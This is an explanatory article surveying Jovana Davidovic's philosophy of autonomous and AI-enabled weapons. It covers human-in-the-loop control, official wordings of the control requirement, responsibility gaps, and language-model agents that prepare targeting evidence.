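# Jovana Davidovic on autonomous weapons, human control and responsibility

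## Autonomous weapons and the demand for human control

Jovana Davidovic is a philosopher who writes on the ethics of war and, in recent years, on weapons that use artificial intelligence. Governments, campaigners and scholars widely agree that people should keep control over such weapons, though they mean different things by "control". Davidovic examines what that control is for and where in the use of a weapon people can exercise it.

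### What counts as an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), uses a similar definition. In the directive, "selecting" a target means identifying an individual target or a specific group of targets for attack. A weapon that attacks only what an operator has already selected is semi-autonomous, even if it tracks the target, times the shot and steers itself during the final approach.

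A semi-autonomous weapon and an autonomous one could have the same electronics and differ only in how specifically the operator chooses the target. If the operator picks out a particular formation of enemy tanks, that is a specific target group, and a missile that guides itself to those tanks is semi-autonomous. If the operator names only a model of tank, that is a general class, and a weapon that searches for tanks of that model is autonomous. AI is not part of the definition, so a weapon that follows fixed rules written decades ago is autonomous if it picks its own targets.

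An AI-enabled weapon uses AI somewhere in targeting, whether or not a person makes the final decision. If software flags vehicles in drone footage and an officer looks at them and orders a strike on one, the weapon is AI-enabled but not autonomous.

The broader category matters because AI can enter at any point in what militaries call the kill chain, the sequence of steps from gathering data and finding a target to striking it. Analysts or software combine reports from drones, satellites, radar and intercepted messages into one picture of the battlefield, a step known as data fusion. A person or software marks an object in that picture as a target. A commander then chooses a weapon and authorises its use, and the weapon strikes. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, Davidovic (2026) describes Lattice, a battle-management platform from the US firm Anduril. Lattice merges data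 from thousands of sensors, ranks what seems important, recommends actions such as sending a drone for a second look, and can pass tasks to the weapons connected to it.

It is debatable whether software of this kind is itself a weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the software that fuses sensor feeds and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. The directive, on a plain reading, does not cover some of this software, because it does not apply to autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. An article in Just Security, a law and policy site, argues more generally that "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning and that people routinely treat the narrower terms as interchangeable. People who disagree about autonomous weapons may well have different machines in mind.

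### In, on and out of the loop

Most discussions of control describe the operator as in, on or out of "the loop". For example, when a missile approaches a warship, the ship's radar detects it and a computer works out how to intercept it. If a human is in the loop, the system does not fire until an officer approves that shot. If the human is on the loop, the system fires by itself while an officer watches and can stop it. If the human is out of the loop, the crew has switched the system on and nobody can approve or halt a particular shot. The crew may have only seconds, so waiting for approval can lose the ship, but firing without it can put a friendly aircraft at risk if the computer has misidentified it.

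In practice, ships mix these arrangements. In *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?*, Davidovic (2022) describes the Aegis system, which dates from the 1970s, can track and engage more than 100 targets at once, and operates at four levels of autonomy. Taking into account where the ship is sailing, the commander chooses "doctrines" that set how much the system may do alone against each kind of threat, so it might need an officer's approval for some kinds but not others. Davidovic counts this as a form of human judgment, because the commander's intentions shape what the system does even though the commander does not make every decision.

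The U.S. Department of Defense classes on-the-loop weapons as autonomous and calls them "operator-supervised". It exempts them from its special senior review when they defend crewed ships or bases against sudden or massed attacks and target only objects.

A weakness of this vocabulary is that whether a human is in the loop depends on where one draws the loop. A writer in the magazine Providence illustrates this with an air-to-air missile that entered service in 1991. The pilot identifies an aircraft on radar, judges it hostile and releases the missile. The missile then flies to a set volume of space, switches on its own radar, finds the aircraft and calculates the best course to hit it. There is a human in the loop if it includes the pilot's decision to fire, but not if it covers only the missile's choice of course. The same writer objects that loop language starts with the machine's task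 and fits the person in afterwards, when it would make more sense to settle the human task first. The terms work well enough for the warship, because everyone can see which decision is at issue, but less well for a kill chain whose many decisions are spread over many people and programs.

### The demand and its wordings

The best-known wording of the demand is "meaningful human control". Article 36, a British group that campaigns against the harm weapons do to civilians, introduced the phrase in 2013. The group used "meaningful" to require real and informed control over the use of force, which is more than pressing a button whenever a computer prompts it. States and scholars adopted the phrase without agreeing on a definition. In Davidovic's summary, supporters of the demand usually argue from safety and precision, from the need to have someone responsible when things go wrong, and from the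 dignity of the people a weapon might kill.

Official US wording is looser. Directive 3000.09 requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". Judgment can come earlier than control. A commander exercises it by deciding where a weapon may operate and what it may attack before launching it, and the directive does not require anyone to approve each attack afterwards. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* noted that the 2012 version neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a human in the loop. The 2023 version kept the sentence on human judgment. According to the writer in Providence, defence officials still regularly assure audiences that a human will always be in the loop. The writer could find only one such commitment in US defence policy, the one on nuclear weapons in the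 2022 Nuclear Posture Review.

Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that neither version of the directive makes clear how much judgment is appropriate or who decides. The directive partly settles who decides. Unless a system is exempt, three senior officials must approve it before formal development, and a slightly different trio must approve it again before the military fields it. The directive also requires realistic testing against adversaries who adapt, and a weapon that cannot finish its attack within the intended time and area must either break off or request operator input. These rules all apply to a weapon and its intended uses. The directive doesn't specify how much judgment a commander must exercise in a particular situation, beyond a general duty to act with appropriate care and within the law of war.

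That text may soon change. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, gave the defense secretary 90 days to update the directive and required annual reviews after that. In a letter a week later, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, quoted the memorandum's aim of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and asked how the Pentagon would prevent friendly fire and civilian deaths if it fielded weapons faster. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* put the deadline in early September. News coverage since then shows no sign of a published revision, so the January 2023 wording seems to be the latest public version, though a newer text may exist.

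The third wording comes from the United Nations, where a Group of Governmental Experts negotiates on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms with excessive or indiscriminate effects. The group's draft of 18 December 2025, which Davidovic quotes, calls for "context-appropriate human judgment and control" so that the use and effects of these weapons comply with international law. The main rules are that attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians, must not cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and must take precautions. The phrase combines "judgment", the American term, with "control", the campaigners' term, and how much of each is required depends on the circumstances.

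The group's chair kept the phrase in a text of April 2026. In JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them*, the international lawyer Elliot Winter sets out the conditions that go with it:

- a responsible chain of command operates the weapon;
- people can adequately anticipate and control its effects;
- the system cannot significantly change the parameters of its own mission;
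- people can deactivate it in time;
- it stays within a defined perimeter.

Winter criticizes the list for not settling how far an operator must be able to step in during an attack. A weapon could meet every condition without anyone approving a single strike. This fits a wider trend in the talks, where Davidovic sees growing agreement that people may exercise the necessary judgment before they deploy a weapon.

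The warship example shows how these wordings differ. Under "meaningful human control", a critic might conclude that even a human in the loop falls short, because an officer with a few seconds and one screen may not really decide anything. Under the US wording, the commander may already have done enough by choosing the ship's doctrines that morning. Under the UN wording, the ship's location would presumably matter, since an automatic setting that suits open ocean could be unacceptable in a strait full of civilian traffic.

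US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November 2026 that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). About a week later, Udinmwen noted that neither side had explained how the agreement would work (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

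### Davidovic's posts and writings

Davidovic is an associate professor of philosophy at the University of Iowa, with a secondary appointment at its law school and Center for Human Rights. They are also a senior researcher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, where they and Greg Reichberg lead a project, funded by the Research Council of Norway, on the ethical risks of AI-enabled weapons. They are a senior research fellow at the US Naval Academy's Stockdale Center for Ethical Leadership, where they were a resident fellow in 2021–22, and chief ethics officer of BABL AI, a consultancy that audits algorithms. Some of their writing is for philosophers, and some is for military officers and officials.

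The main works from 2022 to 2026 each take up a different question about human control.

- 2022: In the essay that discusses Aegis, written for the defence site *War on the Rocks*, Davidovic asks whether putting a human in the loop really makes AI-enabled weapons safer or their use more ethical.
- 2023: A short journal article asks what people want human control for, and separates five purposes that call for different arrangements.
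- 2025: Davidovic (2025), in *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare*, asks in what ways humans can exert control over AI in war. The comment, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, proposes that policymakers spell out why they want people involved, what kind of involvement they seek and what exactly their policies govern.
- 2026: The paper on the kill chain asks whether human judgment still has any effect once language-model agents do the data fusion. Such an agent is a system in which a large language model plans steps, uses tools and keeps a memory in pursuit of a goal. Davidovic presented the work to audiences at the 2026 REAIM summit, part of an international process on responsible military AI.

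PRIO also lists an article in *Oxford Intersections: AI in Society*, a chapter in *Just War Theory and Artificial Intelligence*, and a report on how to test and evaluate AI-enabled weapons.

Three questions connect this work to the wider debate. Does having a human in the loop make the use of an autonomous or AI-enabled weapon ethical? When such a weapon does wrongful harm, does its autonomy leave a responsibility gap, where it seems someone should answer for the harm but nobody meets the conditions for being responsible? Which weapons, or which uses of AI in the kill chain, should states ban?

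## Human approval in weapons that search for targets

Davidovic thinks a human in the loop sometimes makes the use of a weapon more ethical, but less often than most people assume. In a 2022 essay, Davidovic bases this argument largely on weapons that search an area for targets. A person may take part in the use of these weapons at several points or only before launch.

### What people decide in CODE, Aegis and HARPY

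CODE (Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment) was a programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. It produced software that lets one person command a group of drones. According to DARPA's *CODE* page, the drones would keep recommending joint actions to a supervisor, who would approve or reject them. Drawing on Paul Scharre's book *Army of None*, Davidovic writes that a person exercises control three times in a search-and-destroy mission. The person draws a box on the map for the drones to search, confirms that what the drones have found is an enemy target, and accepts the plan of attack.

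With Aegis, the commander can do most of this work before any threat appears, by choosing the ship's doctrines. The operators of HARPY, an Israeli weapon, do even more of it in advance. Before launch, they program HARPY to circle over a chosen area, look for transmitting radars, and destroy them without anyone confirming the particular radar. HARPY does not target people, though Davidovic mentions worries that it cannot assess the harm to anyone nearby.

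The CODE programme has ended, but companies have continued to use its software. In February 2019 a team in the Arizona desert flew six drones alongside up to 14 simulated ones, against simulated targets, with communications and GPS cut off. DARPA (2019) reported that the aircraft carried out their objectives and that the Navy's air systems command would take over the software that year. The drone maker General Atomics flew a jet-powered Avenger with the software in October 2020, according to ASDNews' *GA-ASI Demos Government-Supplied Code Autonomy Engine* (2020). Raytheon used it in a US Army demonstration in 2024, and RTX (2024) reported that the drones needed human guidance only for critical decisions.

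This history makes CODE a less clear model of human control, because two of the three decisions need a working radio link and DARPA built the software for places where the enemy jams such links. Davidovic notes that the drones rely more on autonomy as jamming gets worse. In its account of the 2019 test, DARPA does not specify whether the aircraft could attack a target that nobody had confirmed.

### When approval makes a weapon less safe

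Some weapons may work worse if a person must approve each action. A ship's defences may have to fire faster than anyone can react. When drones share data and constantly adjust to it, an operator may be unable to tell why the group recommends a strike. Davidovic argues that if such a system makes fewer mistakes on its own, it is very hard to justify requiring approval on safety grounds.

The argument is conditional, and Davidovic gives no test results for either kind of system. They describe hundreds of drones exchanging information, while DARPA's 2019 test had at most 20 aircraft, most of them simulated. Militaries would have to measure, for each weapon, whether approval helps or hurts.

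Michael Santoro, a professor of management, makes a broader case in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point. Soldiers who know only that a reported threat involves a white van judge any white van they see by its movements, its timing and whether its behaviour is unusual for the area. Santoro argues that if those cues are regular enough to guide a soldier, engineers can in principle build them into a model, and that if they aren't, the soldier is relying on intuition under stress. Any policy on firing also trades missed attackers against civilians killed by mistake, and Santoro wants that balance set in advance rather than by whoever is at the controls. People would still monitor the system for signs that it was failing as a whole.

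This would be hard in practice, because someone has to collect data on how vans normally move in that particular town, and the pattern may change within a week of the fighting reaching it. Santoro's point about the trade-off is stronger, since a soldier with ten seconds is badly placed to decide how much risk to civilians is acceptable.

### When approval becomes empty

An operator may have little control even with enough time and a clear explanation. Davidovic traces this problem to testing. Militaries test a weapon together with its trained operators, as they should. If the combination makes too many mistakes, developers often change the display or the training instead of the algorithm. They keep making changes until operators reliably give the "right" answer, and by then they have shaped the human check to agree with the machine.

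Davidovic imagines software that estimates how likely an object is to be a legitimate target, for use by a ship's officers, and that does this better than people. During testing, though, staff keep distrusting it when the target is next to something that looks like a school bus but isn't one, or when lights flash in a corner of the screen. After the developers remove this distracting information, the staff trust the software more, and later checks show that they were right to.

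In this example the change does improve accuracy. But the object could one day be a school bus, and an officer can't object to something the display has hidden. Not all tuning has this effect. A sharper map may also make operators agree more often, but it helps them notice errors. Testers could tell the difference by planting wrong recommendations and counting how many the operators reject. Davidovic's argument therefore gives a reason to distrust approval that nobody has tested in this way, but it doesn't show that approval is always meaningless. Davidovic's 2026 paper raises the same concern about an earlier step, in which language-model agents prepare the information before an officer sees it.

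In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, defends human control against the charge that it is an illusion, but agrees that a human in the loop may only press a button on cue. One of DiNapoli's examples is C-RAM, a gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. A person certifies the target, but has so little time that some critics count that person as out of the loop.

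DiNapoli would drop the talk of loops and keep the term "meaningful human control". In DiNapoli's view, a person has such control when they can "understand and shape" what a system does. People can exercise it by designing and testing the system, operating it, or supervising it, and when they do less of one, they need to do more of another. So even C-RAM in its fully automatic mode can be under meaningful control if engineers have set its limits well and tested it thoroughly.

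Critics often object that no human can check conclusions drawn from so much data at such speed. DiNapoli replies that an orchestra's conductor controls the performance without playing every instrument. This is a good answer to the worry about speed and volume, but a weaker one to the school bus example, because a conductor can hear a wrong note, while the officer sees only what the developers chose to display. DiNapoli's definition still covers this problem, because an officer who does not understand what the display leaves out does not meet the "understand" half of it.

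DiNapoli cites Davidovic's 2022 essay as an example of scholars treating "human in the loop" and "meaningful human control" as the same thing, although Davidovic explicitly writes that meaningful control need not involve a person pressing a button at the last stage. Both accept control exercised earlier, so they disagree less than the citation suggests. They differ on whether the phrase "meaningful human control" is worth keeping. DiNapoli compares it to the "reasonable person" of negligence law, a vague standard that courts have made workable, whereas Davidovic fears that it reassures people about unsolved problems.

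### One target or a class of targets

The most contested part of the essay is about weapons that choose their own targets. Davidovic sees no significant moral difference between an operator picking out one person to attack and drawing a box and defining the targets inside it, provided the information is equally good. Suppose a soldier in enemy uniform approaches a friendly base through enemy territory, carrying a rocket launcher. An officer could order an attack on that soldier for those reasons, or set an automatic base defence to attack anyone who meets the same conditions. Davidovic thinks any moral difference depends on which method works better, and that the officer's distance from the final decision does not matter in itself.

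The proviso about information is hard to meet. An officer who picks out one soldier knows something about that soldier now, while an officer who defines a class knows only what would make someone a target and relies on sensors to apply the description later. By then the soldier may have dropped the launcher and be trying to surrender, or the sensors may mistake a rolled-up carpet for a launcher. The two cases are equal only if the machine detects such things as reliably as the officer would. HARPY is a much easier case than the base defence because there is less to detect with a transmitting radar.

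The philosopher Nathan Wood (2026) gives a fuller defence of weapons that run with nobody in or on the loop. He borrows a distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules a weapon follows, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. He argues that control over the policy loop is enough if the operators know the weapon's limits and plan around them.

Wood's main example is an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibration. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer or a large farm vehicle. Its operators could keep it away from farmland and building sites, or send it at night, when farmers are unlikely to be out. They could program it to switch off after an hour, require matching readings from several sensors before it attacks, or load a list of markings it must never strike. Each restriction removes some of the ways it could go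 wrong. Wood rules out weapons that continue learning in the field, because nobody could plan around limits that keep changing.

Used like this, the weapon is "will-extending", meaning it carries out a decision a person has already made. Wood contrasts it with "will-offloading" systems, typically software that recommends targets for people to approve. The recommendation comes first and influences everything the person thinks afterwards, so someone who signs off each strike may be deciding less than someone who launches an autonomous weapon after careful planning. This argument has the same conclusion as the school bus example but is based on the psychology of advice rather than on how developers test.

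Wood's standard for control is weak in places, though. Wood holds that a person who fires blindly into the air still has meaningful control of the gun but uses it with criminal negligence. Elsewhere Wood requires operators to know a weapon well enough to foresee roughly what it will do, and the blind shooter fails that requirement. Someone who wants human control in order to protect civilians would need the stricter standard.

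### What the person is there for

Whether these arguments succeed depends on why people want a human involved. Each of the five purposes for human involvement in Davidovic's 2023 article would put the human in a different place.

| Purpose | Where the person should stand |
|---|---|
| Safety and precision | Wherever tests show the fewest mistakes: approving attacks, supervising, or only deciding when to deploy |
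| Responsibility | In any of several places, as long as everyone knows beforehand who answers for what |
| Dignity | At the very end of the kill chain, so that a person's decision directly causes the death |
| Democratic engagement or consent | Among the people the system affects, with enough information to challenge it |
| Institutional stability | Wherever the person's presence gives the public confidence |

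Democratic engagement fits civilian uses better than war. Davidovic's example is a prisoner who challenges the risk score a parole board relied on, but an enemy soldier has no procedure for challenging a targeting decision. Institutional stability is an odd purpose because the mere appearance of control can serve it. For example, a driverless car might have a backup driver who makes no measurable difference to safety but reassures pedestrians. Davidovic leaves open whether reassurance is a good reason to keep the driver. The 2022 essay had treated the appearance of control as a danger.

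According to PRIO (2025), Davidovic's 2025 comment considers the types and targets of human involvement as well as its purposes. A "target" here is what the policy governs, not what a weapon strikes. A policy for something like CODE could name safety as the purpose and confirmation of each strike target as the type, and state whether it governs only the drones or also the target-recognition software. Davidovic warns that without such detail, policies may remain aspirations that nobody can act on. *Stop Saying “AI”* (2026), a paper on military systems, makes a similar complaint about Davidovic's own vocabulary, listing a 2025 work by Davidovic among those that use "AI" imprecisely.

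An example with invented numbers shows how much the purpose matters. Suppose a military runs 1,000 trial engagements with a search weapon acting alone and another 1,000 in which a person must approve each attack. The weapon makes 12 wrongful strikes acting alone and 20 with approval. Approval can add wrongful strikes, even though the person can only refuse attacks, because it takes time, and civilians may walk into the area while the weapon waits. Operators may also redirect the weapon to the wrong target.

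If the purpose is safety, the military should drop the approval step, because keeping it leads to eight more wrongful strikes per 1,000 engagements. But it should first check that the gap is real, since in trials of this size a gap of eight or more would appear by chance a little under one time in five even if approval made no difference. It should also count the attackers that each arrangement missed, for the reason Santoro gives.

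If the purpose of approval is to protect dignity, the same figures support a different choice. Someone who believes that a machine wrongs a person by killing them without a human decision will keep the approval step and must accept the eight extra strikes that come with it. How many extra strikes are too many depends on whether dignity is an absolute rule or one consideration among several. The approval also has to be a real decision, because if developers have tuned the display until operators accept nearly everything, the approval step still leads to extra strikes but doesn't protect dignity.

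### Dignity and moral reasons

The dignity objection is the most direct challenge to Davidovic's claim about classes of targets. Its supporters argue that how well a weapon works does not settle whether it may kill. DiNapoli quotes Kathleen Lawand of the International Committee of the Red Cross, who said in 2018, "Decisions to kill, injure and destroy must remain with humans." Peter Asaro, who co-founded a campaign group on robot weapons, argues that a legitimate decision to kill needs a trained and well-informed person with enough time to deliberate. In Asaro's view, the law of war gives combatants a duty to think about the human lives their actions will take, as well as to calculate correctly.

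A related objection is that machines cannot act for moral reasons. A soldier can hold fire out of mercy, or shoot because it is the only way to save a comrade. A machine that produces the same results has no reasons, so on this view nobody has properly judged that the person it kills should die. Wood agrees that machines don't decide anything, but concludes that the reasons behind the attack belong to the people who set the rules, just as the reasons for firing a long-range shell belong to the gunners, who may never see whom it hits.

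That reply works well against the objection that nobody had a reason for the attack, but less well against the objection that someone must have considered the particular person attacked. The officer who programs the base defence has a reason to kill whoever fits the description, but has never thought about the individual who turns up. Supporters of the dignity objection would then have to explain why artillery against unseen soldiers is acceptable. They might answer that gunners at least judge who is at the target at the time, while the automatic defence leaves that judgment to a sensor. That difference is real, but perhaps small when the gunners are firing at map coordinates.

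DiNapoli illustrates the objection with an autonomous Reaper drone that follows a group of enemy fighters through a crowded street. The drone waits until they turn into a quieter street and then fires, killing the fighters and several civilians. The strike may well be lawful, since the drone took precautions and the civilian deaths were not excessive for the military gain. But there were no civilians one block further on, and a human operator might have waited. DiNapoli concedes that AI could come to apply the legal rules better than people do, but still wants a person involved because someone on one side of a war should recognise the humanity of those on the other.

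The example is not decisive, because engineers could program the drone to wait whenever a safer moment is likely. But they would have to think of that beforehand, along with every other case where a decent person would do more than the law requires. The example is also hard to reconcile with DiNapoli's view that design and testing can provide enough control. Good design may be enough for C-RAM, which shoots at rockets. But if the reason for control is to recognise the humanity of the people under attack, a weapon that hunts people seems to need someone paying attention during the attack.

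In the 2022 essay, Davidovic writes that they are not persuaded by the dignity objection, but they don't refute it. They ask whether there is any moral reason to add a person when the system works as well without one. Their 2023 list allows for such a reason, since on most accounts dignity requires a person as the final link. The claim about classes of targets is therefore much stronger against people who want human control for safety than against those who want it for dignity.

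### Situations that testing did not foresee

Even as a measure of safety, an average can mislead if conditions in war differ from those in the tests. For example, suppose that 50 of each 1,000 trials in the invented figures involved something unfamiliar, such as a new kind of civilian vehicle.

| Wrongful strikes | Weapon alone | With human approval |
|---|---|---|
| 950 familiar engagements | 4 | 18 |
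| 50 unfamiliar engagements | 8 | 2 |
| All 1,000 | 12 | 20 |

The totals are the same as before, and the weapon alone still looks safer. But if 300 of every 1,000 engagements in a real war were unfamiliar, then at the same error rates the weapon alone would make about 51 wrongful strikes and the weapon with approval about 25. Approval becomes the safer choice once roughly 11 per cent of engagements are unfamiliar, which a commander could not tell from the overall averages.

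Davidovic accepted in 2023 that a person in the loop makes sense where context is hard to model or conditions might change unexpectedly. In the Modern War Institute essay, Santoro doubts that one operator under extreme pressure would do better in a situation too new for a model trained on extensive data. A partial answer is that the operator doesn't need to understand the situation, only to notice that something is odd and hold fire. That helps when waiting is safe, as it often is for a drone over a road, but not when a missile is seconds from hitting a ship.

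The restrictions Wood recommends are another way to deal with the problem. A weapon that searches a small area for an hour will meet fewer surprises than one that roams for a day. But its operators still have to estimate how many surprises remain, and the enemy has an incentive to create more, for instance by moving its tanks among the bulldozers.

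## Responsibility when software selects the target or the evidence

A weapon that makes fewer mistakes than people will still make some. Suppose an autonomous weapon searching a town for enemy soldiers mistakes police uniforms for army ones and kills six police officers, who are normally civilians under the law of war. The example comes from Heller (2023), an international lawyer who defends autonomous weapons, except for the town and the number of dead. Nobody involved wanted to kill police officers, and it is not obvious who deserves blame.

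### Why everyone may have an excuse

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the premise that people can be held responsible only if they know the relevant facts and can choose freely among alternatives. With ordinary machines, the operating manual helps to settle who meets these conditions. It lists what the machine will do, so an operator who follows it can predict the machine's behaviour and takes over control from the manufacturer. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes, because candles aren't supposed to do that.

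A machine that keeps learning doesn't fit this scheme. Matthias imagines a vehicle on Mars that stores images of the ground it has crossed, records how difficult each stretch was, and uses those records to steer. It drives into a hole, though the operator gave no command to go there. The programmer can say that the method was sound and that the vehicle relied on things it learned after landing, which nobody on Earth could have predicted.

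The people behind the police strike have similar excuses:

- The programmer trained the software on many uniforms but could not foresee every uniform in every town.
- The commander sent in a weapon that had passed its tests and had no reason to suspect this weakness.
- The operator launched the weapon as instructed and did not choose whom it attacked.

Each of them had some control over the weapon, but none knew it would attack police officers. Matthias thinks society cannot realistically give up learning machines, and so faces a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't close. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, whom Heller quotes, concludes instead that it is unethical to use such weapons unless someone can be held responsible for what they do.

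These excuses are weaker if the weapon's software stays fixed after testing, as Wood would require. Its makers still can't predict each strike, but they can measure how often it makes mistakes and with what kinds of target. A commander who knows that it misidentifies one person in fifty and still launches it into a crowded town has knowingly risked civilians' lives. The philosopher Himmelreich argued in 2019 that commanders have enough control over autonomous weapons to be responsible for the harm. It remains hard to hold anyone responsible for errors that no reasonable test would have revealed.

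Some philosophers think the real problem is too much responsibility, because many people contribute to the harm and several of them are responsible at once. In the police strike, they might include the testers who never tried police uniforms and the officials who bought the weapon. But people can contribute to a death without being at fault for it, and if everyone took proper care, identifying more contributors does not make any of them culpable. The paper *Responsibility Gaps* says a gap exists when the leading theories cannot assign as much responsibility as strong intuitions call for, so there can be a gap even if several people each bear a little blame.

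### What kind of responsibility

In 2023 Davidovic pointed out that people who want someone to be "responsible" may want different things. Accountability can mean knowing why a system decided one way rather than another, so that others can judge whether its reasons were lawful or fair. Software can sometimes provide this knowledge. One tool, LIME, estimates which features of an input led an algorithm to its output. After the police strike, it might show that the weapon had reacted to caps and belts. Investigators would then know why the officers died, but not whom to blame. Davidovic argues that there must be a person to blame, because at present nobody can hold a machine responsible in any meaningful sense.

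Davidovic also separates blame from liability to defensive harm and liability to punishment. A person is liable to defensive harm if others would not wrong them by harming them to stop a threat. Suppose the police officers' colleagues could have stopped the weapon only by attacking the control station. Some philosophers would say the operator was liable to that attack because they chose to launch something dangerous, even if they deserve neither blame nor punishment. Legal responsibility can also differ, since under strict liability the weapon's owner pays for the damage whether or not anyone was at fault.

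Davidovic's practical answer is to assign responsibility clearly in advance, following existing roles or even arbitrarily. For example, a military could make the office that bought the weapon responsible for recognition errors and the commander responsible for the choice of area. Davidovic adds that the responsible person probably needs the system explained well enough to form a justified belief about it. Without such an explanation, they may never be justified in using the system, and on some accounts their ignorance would excuse them if it failed.

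This answer works better for legal responsibility than for blame. A military can decide beforehand who will pay compensation or lose their post, but it can't make someone blameworthy for a fact they had no way of knowing. Requiring a justified belief protects people from becoming scapegoats, but it may also leave part of the gap.

In *Bridging Responsibility Gaps for Warfighting AI*, Davidovic (2025) returns to the problem in a military setting. Werner (2025) reports in *BABL AI Chief Ethics Officer Publishes Groundbreaking Research on Responsibility*, an announcement from Davidovic's own firm, that the paper distinguishes several kinds of gap, with causes ranging from opaque algorithms to decisions spread over many people. The paper's remedies are organisational design, human oversight and technical transparency. Davidovic wants militaries to assign responsibility clearly to institutions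 as well as individuals at every stage, from development through deployment to the review after an attack.

Separating the causes helps because each needs a different remedy. If nobody could tell what the weapon's software relied on when it recognised a soldier, more transparency might have prevented the strike on the police. If testers found the problem but their report never reached the commander, the organisation failed, and a clearer algorithm would not have helped. Even when no individual deserves blame, an institution can compensate the families and withdraw the weapon, though this won't satisfy someone who thinks somebody must be to blame for a wrongful killing.

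### Are human mistakes any different?

Heller objects to the gap argument because human soldiers leave a gap too. A soldier who honestly mistakes a Red Cross ambulance for a tank and attacks it has committed no war crime, even if the mistake was grossly negligent, because a war crime requires intention, knowledge or, under some bodies of law, recklessness. Such mistakes are common. Heller cites one estimate that misidentification caused 70 per cent of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq, and another that it caused half of those in Afghanistan. He concludes that a gap counts against autonomous weapons only if it is larger than the one soldiers leave.

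Heller also thinks that having many people involved can make it easier to find someone criminally responsible, because only one of them needs the guilty knowledge. If the programmer had seen the weapon confuse uniforms in testing and kept quiet, a court could convict the programmer of aiding and abetting, even though the officer who activated the weapon didn't know about the problem. After one such strike, anyone involved in another would find it hard to claim they hadn't known of the risk.

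Commanders are harder to hold criminally responsible. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that prosecutors need not identify the individual perpetrator if the perpetrator belonged to a group under the commander's control. But the commander can be held responsible only if someone in that group committed a crime. In *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes*, Scharf and Bazzy (2026) propose adapting the rules on commanders and accessories to war crimes generated by AI.

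Heller's test can lead to a different conclusion from a simple count of wrongful strikes. In an invented example, soldiers carry out 20 wrongful strikes in 1,000 attacks, 15 of them honest mistakes and 5 of them crimes. An autonomous weapon carries out 18 in the same number of attacks, all of them errors that nobody foresaw. The total falls by two, but the number for which nobody is criminally responsible rises from 15 to 18. Heller values punishment mainly because it deters future crimes, so he would presumably still prefer the weapon unless the loss of deterrence led to more than two extra wrongful strikes, whereas someone who thinks that victims are owed a culprit might not.

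Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, agrees that most mistakes in war go unpunished but denies that this is inevitable. The law mainly targets intended harm, and governments have shown little will to pursue cases of unintended harm. Bo would change this lack of accountability rather than use it as the standard for new weapons.

Davidovic also doubts that anyone can cleanly separate human errors from machine errors. Her example is Lavender, Israeli software that marks people as targets. One source told +972 Magazine that they spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mostly to check that the person was male. If the target was a civilian, the mistake may have begun with an assumption in the software, such as that people who often change their phone number are likely to be fighters. The software then applied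 it, and the officer had too little time to notice.

In such cases the blame may fall on whoever was nearest. Bo cites studies of aviation accidents in which automated systems had taken over much of the flying but responsibility stayed with the pilot. The officer with 20 seconds could end up in the same position. When Bo wrote, nobody had been prosecuted for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or AI-enabled targeting. She expects the law to focus more on people who fail to supervise a system, and on what risks they could foresee and understand. That would cover a commander who ignored a test report, but with some opaque software it may be impossible to establish what anyone could have foreseen.

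In his reply, *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), Heller defends the comparison with human soldiers but doesn't return to accountability. He treats it as an empirical question whether targeting software makes people's decisions better or worse. He notes that people sometimes trust a machine too much, but they also reject accurate recommendations.

Heller is right that unpunished mistakes also occur without autonomous weapons, so they alone are a poor reason for a ban. They are also a poor reason to leave the law as it is. Bo's point about linked errors makes comparison harder, but a military can still compare one whole arrangement of people and software with another. Her warning about the nearest operator applies directly to Davidovic's proposal, since responsibility could be clearly assigned to the wrong person.

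### Agents that prepare the evidence

In the police strike, the weapon chose the target. In the paper of April 2026, Davidovic considers a harder case, in which an officer may approve every strike but a language-model agent has prepared the evidence. Davidovic knows of no public evidence that Lattice, their main example of battle-management software, runs on such an agent, but expects militaries to adopt such agents. In its AI strategy of January 2026, the US military promised agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Days later, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit offered a $100 million prize for software that would let people direct autonomous vehicles in plain language.

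Davidovic imagines a commander who thinks a hostage is on one of several trucks and tells the agent to work out which. An older system could pursue only goals programmed or trained into it beforehand. The agent can plan a search, notice that three cameras picked up a little blue that matches the hostage's clothes, and report which truck most likely holds the hostage. Four features make this possible, and each moves decisions from people to the agent.

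| Feature | What the agent can do | What people may no longer decide |
|---|---|---|
| Initiative | Send another sensor, or carry on with less certainty, without asking | When the evidence is good enough and when to consult a person |
| Interpretation | Read sensor data, intercepted messages and patrol reports together and resolve conflicts between them | Which reports to believe |
| Goal-orientedness | Break an order into smaller goals and reorder them as things change | What the order means in practice |
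| Dynamic memory | Raise a threat rating because a similar radar pattern once came before an ambush | Which past events matter now |

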